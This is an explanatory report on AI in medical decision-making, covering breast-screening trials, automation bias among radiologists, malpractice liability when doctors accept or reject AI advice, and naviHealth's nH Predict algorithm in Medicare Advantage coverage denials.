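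The table combines screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with follow-up results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

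| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, 76 of whom had cancer, so there were only about seven more false alarms.

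The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of reserving second readings for the riskiest mammograms. According to Conti and colleagues, the standard readings were also "unblinded", meaning the second radiologist could know the first one's opinion. The AI arrangement therefore did better than double reading that wasn't fully independent, and its advantage over two fully separate readings might be smaller.

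### Cancers that appear between screenings

When a radiologist wrongly calls a mammogram normal, the mistake becomes visible only if the woman is diagnosed with cancer before her next screening, so researchers count interval cancers. In the MASAI trial, these were cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says they are typically more aggressive than other cancers.

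The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable measure. A programme can raise it by finding tumours that would never have harmed anyone, which is called overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment. The main worry is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and sometimes never do. If AI found more DCIS but missed more of the dangerous cancers, the detection rate could rise while women became worse off, and the problem would show up only in the number of interval cancers.

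A programme can't reduce interval cancers to zero, because some tumours grow quickly or don't show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) and none in the other 82.

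In MASAI, the rate was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the reduction could easily be due to chance. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial but suggests more than the statistics support. The researchers had planned to test a more modest claim, that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly passed. For a programme that wants to save labour, passing this test is probably the trial's most important result, because AI almost halved the readings without a large increase in missed cancers.

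The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65. The rest were either cancers that the next screening would have found or cases of overdiagnosis. Many were probably cancers that the next screening would have found, because 53 of the 76 were invasive and about half of the increase in DCIS was high-grade. The higher sensitivity doesn't show which explanation is right, because overdiagnosis raises it too. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers.

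MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and it tested one AI system in one country. Even a software update can change how many radiologists read a given mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, about 13% of those cancers would have gone to a single radiologist with the older version and about 6.5% with the newer one. This update was an improvement, but a programme would have to check that before installing it.

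### The German warning system

Germany tested an arrangement that kept both radiologists. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, made by the German company Vara, had two functions:

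- **Normal triaging** put a "normal" tag on the mammograms that the AI rated least suspicious, about 57% of the total. Radiologists could see the tag in their list of work before they opened the images.
- **The safety net** covered the 1.5% or so that the AI rated most suspicious. The radiologist read these without help. If they called the mammogram unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider.

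The safety net reverses the usual roles, because the radiologist judges first and the AI then checks for mistakes. The AI rated 3,959 mammograms in the AI group as suspicious enough for a warning. The warning appeared in the 2,233 cases where the radiologist had seen nothing wrong. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings and rejected 1,156. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group.

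Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be too strong, since the other radiologist might have noticed the tumour, and one suspicious reader is enough to send a case to the consensus conference. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were right. The researchers plan to find out when they have two to three years of follow-up, which will also show the rate of interval cancers.

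After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same in both groups. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern than in MASAI, where most of the extra cancers were invasive.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the mammograms it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's software lacked a useful zoom feature. The group without AI therefore had a disproportionate number of likely cancers, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis.

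| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and removed a substantial difference in recalls. It compared mammograms that had the same AI prediction and the same pair of readers, and gave most weight to pairs who often read both with and without AI. The method is reasonable, and the results hardly changed when the researchers varied it. But it can't correct for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist switching software because an image looked odd at first glance. Some of PRAIM's authors also work for Vara. MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI finds more cancers, but PRAIM is more useful for showing how radiologists respond to AI.

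### Why the order matters

A radiologist who decides before seeing any warning from the AI gives the screening programme an independent opinion. If the radiologist sees the AI's rating first, it can influence the reading, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the rating is correct.

PRAIM used both orders, since the "normal" tag came before the reading. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Most of that saving is intended, and normal images are quicker to read anyway. But radiologists using the AI software found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, or 13 per 100,000, while those using ordinary software found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The tag may have led some radiologists to overlook cancers. The numbers are small, though, and radiologists may have switched to ordinary software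 when a tagged mammogram worried them, which would produce the same pattern.

Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, but they see this as an advantage because radiologists may then recall fewer healthy women. Their figures support this. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had the tag, and 20 of them had cancer, which is about 94 false alarms for each cancer. The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

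The best-known experiment on AI advice in mammography shows what can go wrong when a rating comes first. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

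| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers assessed fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without one. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a screening programme would accept. But rarer errors may be no easier to catch, because people become less attentive when they watch for something over a long period (vigilance decrement).

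As of October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* still described the result as a signal from a single experiment, but the results of related studies are consistent with it. In one of them, an eye-tracking study, ten NHS readers interpreted 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Missing a cancer that the AI did not mark is an error of omission, the more relevant kind of error for screening because most mammograms have no marks.

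A 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false alarms from AI affect readers. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on these scans, that number fell to 7. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both with and without AI. With only nine readers in the study, the experienced group's unchanged result could be luck, and Dratsch's experienced radiologists were certainly affected by AI errors.

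Reading first doesn't stop the AI from influencing the final answer. In the 2026 study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output. Some changed only how confident they were, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Judging first didn't help the physicians who assessed heart sounds either, although a breast radiologist usually has a sounder first judgment to rely on. Radiologists who know a safety net exists may also become less careful on the first reading. PRAIM might not have captured this effect because its data come from a period when radiologists were still getting used to the software.

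The strictest solution is never to show radiologists the AI's rating while they read. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the AI sent high-scoring mammograms to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Neither PRAIM nor MASAI compared giving the AI's opinion before the radiologist's reading with giving it after, so the case for putting it last rests on these smaller studies and on the logic of double reading.

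### What screening programmes allow

Sweden has gone furthest in adopting AI-supported breast screening. Lång told Lund University that many Swedish regions have started using it and that it is being introduced elsewhere in Europe. A 2026 expert panel paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cites the MASAI results as confirmation that AI-supported reading has a place in future screening.

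Formal rules lag behind practice. Conti and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there were no specific guidelines on using AI as an independent reader. Germany's programme follows a binding national guideline under which two radiologists read every mammogram, so the PRAIM study added AI to double reading without replacing either radiologist. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading may replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks and legal implications.

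Britain is more cautious. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme, according to the researcher Clarisse de Vries, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The committee (2023) invited researchers to lead a prospective evaluation. De Vries's team compared 17 ways of adding AI, and the best used it twice, in place of one human reader and as an extra reader to catch what the others missed. The EDITH trial is meant to test AI further across British screening programmes, according to Labmate Online's *AI boosts breast cancer detection by over 10%, study shows*.

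Other British research shows why the committee might want to test the whole process. Imperial College London reports that a Google system, tested on 115,973 old NHS mammograms, detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader had detected 7.54. But when the AI acted as the second reader, an expert arbitrator had to settle more disagreements than when both readers were human. Some of the labour saved on reading therefore goes into arbitration, and a cancer that only the AI has detected is followed up only if the arbitrator agrees. British women also wait three years between screenings, longer than Swedish women, so a missed cancer has more time to grow.

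### Who answers for a missed cancer

The arrangements differ in how many people look at a mammogram that the AI considers low-risk.

| Arrangement | Radiologists who read it |
|---|---|
| Double reading with a safety net (PRAIM) | Two |
| Risk score decides the number of readers (MASAI) | One |
| AI as the second reader | One, plus an arbitrator if they disagree |
| Mammograms tagged normal go unread (PRAIM's calculation) | None |

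Suppose an AI gives a woman's mammogram a score of 4, a single radiologist sees nothing, and she finds a lump a year later. The radiologist should answer for that reading, judged by what a competent radiologist would have seen. If the Swiss figures are typical, such cancers are often not visible on the mammogram. Expecting one radiologist to find as much as two would be unfair, because the programme removed the second reader and chose 10 as the cut-off. The programme should answer for those decisions, and the provider for any defect in the software, although one low score on a difficult image is hardly proof of a defect.

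A programme that copied the Swedish arrangement could point out that it doesn't miss many more cancers than double reading, and may miss fewer. The woman could reply that a second radiologist might have seen hers. Both may be right, since an arrangement can be better on average and still miss a cancer that double reading would have caught. MASAI would probably be a good defence to a negligence claim, but it would be much weaker for a programme that used different software, sent more mammograms to a single reader, or never counted its own interval cancers.

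A safety net leaves the radiologist more exposed to blame. If a woman whose radiologist rejected one of the 1,156 warnings later develops cancer, the software's records will show that the radiologist was warned. Yet many of those rejections must have been right, because even among the accepted warnings only about one in five led to a cancer diagnosis. If radiologists start accepting every warning to protect themselves, more healthy women will have needless tests.

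If nobody reads a mammogram, there is no radiologist to blame for a missed cancer, but the screening programme can still be asked to justify leaving it unread. The programme would know in advance roughly how many cancers to expect among the unread mammograms. PRAIM's radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, and presumably missed others. Because the programme would be choosing to accept those missed cancers in return for fewer false alarms, this is probably not a case of Matthias's responsibility gap.

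Few disputes have tested any of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care.

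## Radiologists and malpractice: who pays when doctor and AI disagree

Courts have decided very little about patients harmed by AI-assisted care. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that AI had not been central to any documented US malpractice case. Such cases may soon appear. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after it was introduced, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four.

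In the meantime, the best evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public judge an invented doctor.

### What the patient has to prove

A malpractice claim is usually a negligence claim, so the patient must prove duty, breach and causation. Duty is seldom in dispute, because a radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient reasonable care, with or without AI.

Breach is harder to establish. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that American and German law used to base the standard of care mainly on customary practice but now base it on what a competent physician would do in the circumstances. In England, a doctor can usually defend a decision by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided their reasons stand up to scrutiny. So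 a radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning isn't negligent merely because the warning was right.

AI could also raise the standard of care. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using an AI tool once it is accurate enough or common enough.

To prove causation, the patient must show that proper care would have prevented the harm. If a brain bleed was already untreatable when the radiologist missed it, the patient's family may recover nothing, even if the reading was careless.

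Causation is one of the disputes in lawsuits over TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When medical AI reaches the courtroom*, two patients say they had strokes after carotid artery injuries during operations that used it. The manufacturer, Acclarent, had added AI features to the system in 2021. Acclarent's owner says no evidence connects the AI to the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of documents in one of these disputes, without deciding who was at fault. Such documents could show what a manufacturer knew about its system, which a surgeon's notes would not.

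### Sued for rejecting it or for accepting it

Suppose an AI flags a possible bleed on a brain scan and the radiologist decides it is a harmless calcium deposit. If the AI was right, the patient can claim that the radiologist ignored a warning. If the radiologist instead accepts a false flag and needless treatment harms the patient, the patient can claim that the radiologist relied on a machine.

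A 2026 paper by Medical Protection, a British not-for-profit organisation that protects health professionals, warns that clinicians risk becoming the "liability sink" despite having little control over how the AI reaches its conclusions (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*).

In principle, courts judge a doctor's decision by what the doctor could have known at the time, so a reasonable decision that turns out badly is not a breach. A doctor with good reasons should therefore win a malpractice suit whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

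Hindsight makes the doctor's reasons look worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied the Illinois lawsuits, on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a radiologist once they can see the abnormality for themselves. An AI's mark makes the radiologist even harder to defend, because the patient's lawyer can show that the AI had already marked the right spot.

### The missed brain bleed

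A team led by researchers at Brown University tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Each read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, and whether the AI had found the abnormality or missed it too. Some participants also learned the AI's error rates. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, rounded to whole percentages. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises the same comparisons.

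| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned how often its flags are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist's risk of being held liable rose considerably when the AI had found the abnormality, but fell little when the AI had missed it too. Information about the AI's false alarms removed the whole increase in the brain-bleed case and less than half of it in the lung-cancer case. A radiologist accused of ignoring an AI therefore has good reason to want its error rate in evidence, and the provider or hospital would have to know that rate.

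In *Docs' AI risk*, Bettelheim and Owens (November 2026) reported on mock-jury research that also found greater legal risk for doctors who disagree with AI. They suggest that people are wary of AI in medicine but also assume it is never wrong. The effect of the error rates in the brain-bleed case fits this explanation.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, which several of the same researchers published in Nature Health in March 2026. It tested whether the order of work affects how people judge liability. The 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Some were told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available. The others were told that the radiologist had read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75%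 of the first group found a breach of duty, compared with 53% of the second.

If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would be about 11 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The radiologist who read the scan twice had also missed the bleed twice, the second time with the AI's flag in view. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' interpretation that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. But a radiologist who missed a flagged bleed did not defer to the AI, so the participants may instead have thought that two readings showed more effort.

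A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for its legal benefits even if it didn't help patients. The researchers expect it to reduce automation bias, but the evidence for having radiologists judge a scan before they see the AI's result is mixed. Double reading also takes more time, and AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that nobody knows whether it reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

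These experiments all start with a missed abnormality, so they can't show whether using AI makes a radiologist more likely to be sued successfully overall. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten brain bleeds and 56% of those patients would win, which makes five or six successful claims. With AI, the radiologist might miss only four, two of which the AI had flagged. At the rates in the table, that makes two or three successful claims, even though missing a flagged bleed carries more legal risk. The result would be different if the AI's false alarms led the radiologist to ignore it, or if the radiologist searched less carefully because of it.

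### A chemotherapy dose in two countries

Treatment decisions differ from missed findings because an accepted standard treatment may exist, and the AI can recommend something else. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would reject good personalised advice because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

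In the story, chemotherapy harms a patient with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

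| AI's recommendation and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as "60.07", but its statistical comparisons fit 6.07.)

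All three groups rated a doctor who accepted the AI's recommendation of the standard dose as more reasonable than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to the ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI.

The doctor who rejected the standard recommendation had gone against both the AI and ordinary practice, so the low rating could reflect either. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. American adults rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose it was. German physicians rated them 0.76 points higher for the nonstandard dose and 0.24 points higher for the standard one. So an expert who advises a German court might be quite forgiving of an unusual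 treatment if an AI had recommended it.

These are modest differences, and every average was above the midpoint of 4. A lower rating isn't a finding of negligence.

### Mock jurors and real juries

Random assignment helps these experiments isolate the effect of one detail. If two groups read the same story except for the AI's result, that result probably explains any difference between their answers. Real cases can't be compared this way because their patients, doctors and lawyers also differ.

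Mock jurors' answers are poor predictors of real verdicts. Participants in the NEJM AI experiment had fewer details than real jurors would (2 Minute Medicine, 2025). A real jury also hears experts for both sides and has to agree on an answer. Participants in the chemotherapy study were told that the treatment had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing for a patient to prove. The study's German physicians came from four academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than the experts German courts appoint.

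Group decisions could make the effects larger. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from people like those in the Nature Health study, a majority of jurors would initially see a breach in about 95% of juries for a single reading and 47% for a double reading. If juries tend to follow their first majority, the second reading could matter more than the 22-point difference suggests. But a good defence expert could remove the effect.

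The experiments also provide little evidence about England, where a judge normally decides a clinical negligence claim without a jury. Judges are used to the rule against hindsight, though hindsight may still influence them.

### Keeping a doctor in view

Hospitals also worry about public blame, even without a lawsuit. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues studied how people react to a hospital when AI has contributed to an injury, with varying degrees of physician involvement. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* gives the example of a diagnostic AI that misreads an image and delays a patient's care. The University of Cambridge presents the study's findings as a reason for hospitals to combine AI with physicians rather than rely on AI alone.

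This gives hospitals an incentive to keep a doctor involved, but a doctor who has no time to check anything may still reassure the public. The hospital would then protect its reputation by giving patients a more visible person to blame, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The public may also forgive a hospital that a court would hold liable.

### Who should pay

*Ethical and Legal Challenges* reports that most legal experts hold that a radiologist who confirms or rejects an AI's suggestion remains responsible, because the AI is a tool and the doctor's duty includes using it properly. AJMC (March 2026) still described physicians as largely responsible and software companies as having little exposure to liability.

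When the doctor is responsible, the patient knows whom to sue and the doctor has a reason to check the AI's output. Having a reason to check helped the students in Skitka's study who were held accountable. The doctor doesn't necessarily pay the damages personally. An NHS hospital trust is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and American doctors usually carry insurance. But a claim can still damage a doctor's career, and an insurer's payment doesn't make a bad system safer.

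Medical Protection wants the law to change. In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but courts have held that software isn't a "product". A patient harmed by standalone AI therefore can't sue its provider under the Act. The EU, by contrast, is extending its product liability rules to software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this area.

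The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Under its proposal, hospitals and insurers that require a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors, and AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The policy also covers physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

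The disclosure rule would help doctors defend themselves, since jurors who know an AI's error rate may be less harsh. Making a hospital answer for a tool it requires also places responsibility on the party that chose the tool. The protection for doctors is harder to justify if it covers careless decisions. A radiologist who rejects a flag without opening the scan has made the same mistake as one who accepts it without looking. The protection also depends heavily on how "as intended" is interpreted. If a provider instructs doctors to verify every result, a doctor who misses one error may not have used the product as intended, and could lose the protection when it is most needed.

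The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, has more confidence in ordinary negligence law. Phillips describes the consultation draft of its 2026 statement on AI harms, with a final version due that July. The taskforce accepts that standalone AI largely falls outside product liability, although AI built into a product such as a smart fridge would be covered. But it argues that negligence law is flexible enough for courts to examine the conduct of everyone involved.

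In Phillips's example, a hospital might be liable for deploying an AI without assessing or monitoring it, and the manufacturer for inaccurate claims about how well it works. The doctor would be liable only for their own decision. This is fairer than holding the last person to handle the case responsible for everything that came before.

Negligence law is also slow and hard to predict. A patient would need evidence about procurement, testing and software design, perhaps from a company that is abroad or bankrupt. Hardly any cases have been decided, so hospitals have little basis for judging how much care is enough. Phillips expects guidance from professional bodies to fill some of this gap. Negligence can probably handle disputes between doctors and hospitals, but it is a weaker remedy against an AI provider, whose mistakes are the hardest for a patient to prove.

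### What US bodies ask of hospitals and software makers

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has worked with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry, to issue guidance on the responsible use of AI. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen summarise it in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. Under the guidance, a hospital should have a committee to govern AI, test each tool on its own patients before using it, and keep monitoring the tool's accuracy and bias. It should also train staff, report safety events confidentially and, when appropriate, tell patients that AI affects their care.

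The guidance isn't yet an accreditation requirement and doesn't allocate liability, but it could still influence a court. Palmieri and colleagues expect physicians to cite it as evidence that the hospital is responsible for a faulty tool. A hospital that can't afford to comply would then be more exposed to liability, although a court may take limited resources into account. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Among hospitals using AI, 61% had checked its accuracy locally and only 44% had checked it for bias.

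None of the requirements that Palmieri and colleagues list would make a hospital measure how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors. A hospital could show that its AI was 95% accurate without knowing whether its radiologists ever notice the errors in the other 5% of cases.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, it lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so an AI that looks for brain bleeds is still regulated as a device. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or when the user has little time. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more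 permissive about single recommendations when only one option is clinically appropriate.

The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the software's reasoning, but automation bias is a reason to doubt that doctors will. A provider that wants the exemption could test whether doctors using its software catch planted errors. That would be better evidence of review than a screen that displays the reasons.

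The FDA's guidance doesn't allocate liability either. It helps determine which software the agency regulates, while state courts decide most malpractice claims. But if software is exempt because a doctor can check it, its provider can readily argue, when a patient sues, that the doctor should have done so.

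## Insurance coverage: reviewers measured against the nH Predict algorithm

A radiologist who rejects an AI's advice risks a lawsuit if the AI was right. Former employees of the American company naviHealth say that staff there risked their jobs if they disagreed with the nH Predict algorithm too often, even when their own judgment was correct. Formally, staff could always recommend more care, and a physician always made the final decision.

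NaviHealth manages care after hospital stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, which is the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. Much of the public evidence comes from four 2023 stories by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

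Students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment relied less on an automated aid when they were held accountable for their accuracy. NaviHealth also held its staff accountable, but partly for how closely they matched nH Predict's predictions.

### From the estimate to the denial

NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home and produces a target discharge date. It does this by finding similar people in a database of 6 million patients, based on the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities.

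nH Predict's forecast is based on other people's stays and doesn't assess whether the patient still qualifies for care. Even if the forecasts are right on average, patients who are sicker than average will need longer stays. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that people often leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. An algorithm that learns from those stays will predict short stays for reasons unrelated to recovery.

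A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, collects the medical records and runs the algorithm. They then ask for more days or recommend that the insurer stop paying. A naviHealth physician, called a medical director, makes the final decision. After a denial, the patient can leave, stay at their own expense, or appeal, first through faster reviews and eventually to a judge.

The medical director is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no denial goes out without a physician's approval. But the estimate affected the case long before the physician reviewed it. NaviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. If a nursing home objected that a patient was unsafe to leave, a training document suggested replying that the prediction already allowed for severity, and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the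 document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but the question requires the nursing home to prove the forecast wrong.

The physician's review may also have been cursory. In 2021 case managers complained that medical directors were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of these physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company didn't know of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

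### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, went into a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. The algorithm predicted she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days.

Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate and asserted that she had recovered enough that she no longer qualified for coverage. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day because it had concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Her medical notes from that month recorded extreme pain, and she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

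Walter appealed, and to continue her care she spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. She died in December 2022.

The notes contradicted the estimate, and a physician who read them carefully should have seen that. The decision looks like an error of commission, although the medical director may have believed that Walter had recovered and cited the estimate only as support. One case also can't show how common such errors were. UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth, and the targets that STAT later described came after the purchase, so they can't explain what happened to Walter.

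### What a 1% target allows

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%, which is less than 4.8 hours on a predicted stay of 20 days.

However, the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so one patient could stay longer if others left early. The table shows the extra time available if every patient has a predicted stay of 20 days. One case manager had 27 patients when STAT visited, and as many as 40 in another recent week.

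| Patients | Days predicted | Extra time at 3% | Extra time at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 10 | 200 | 6 days | 2 days |
| 27 | 540 | 16.2 days | 5.4 days |

A single patient like Walter, who needed more than three extra weeks, would have used up the whole allowance for 27 patients under either target. The case manager could then meet the target only if other patients left early. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient predicted to stay 20 days returned to hospital after five, the case manager would gain 15 days for other patients, which could improve the case manager's score.

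Chance also affects whether a case manager meets the 1% target. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, but individual stays vary around a 20-day prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who made the right decision for all 27 patients would still exceed the target about 45% of the time. A company with 10,000 such patients would exceed it less than 1% of the time. The target could therefore be a sensible check on the algorithm's forecasts across a whole company, but it is a poor measure of one case manager's work.

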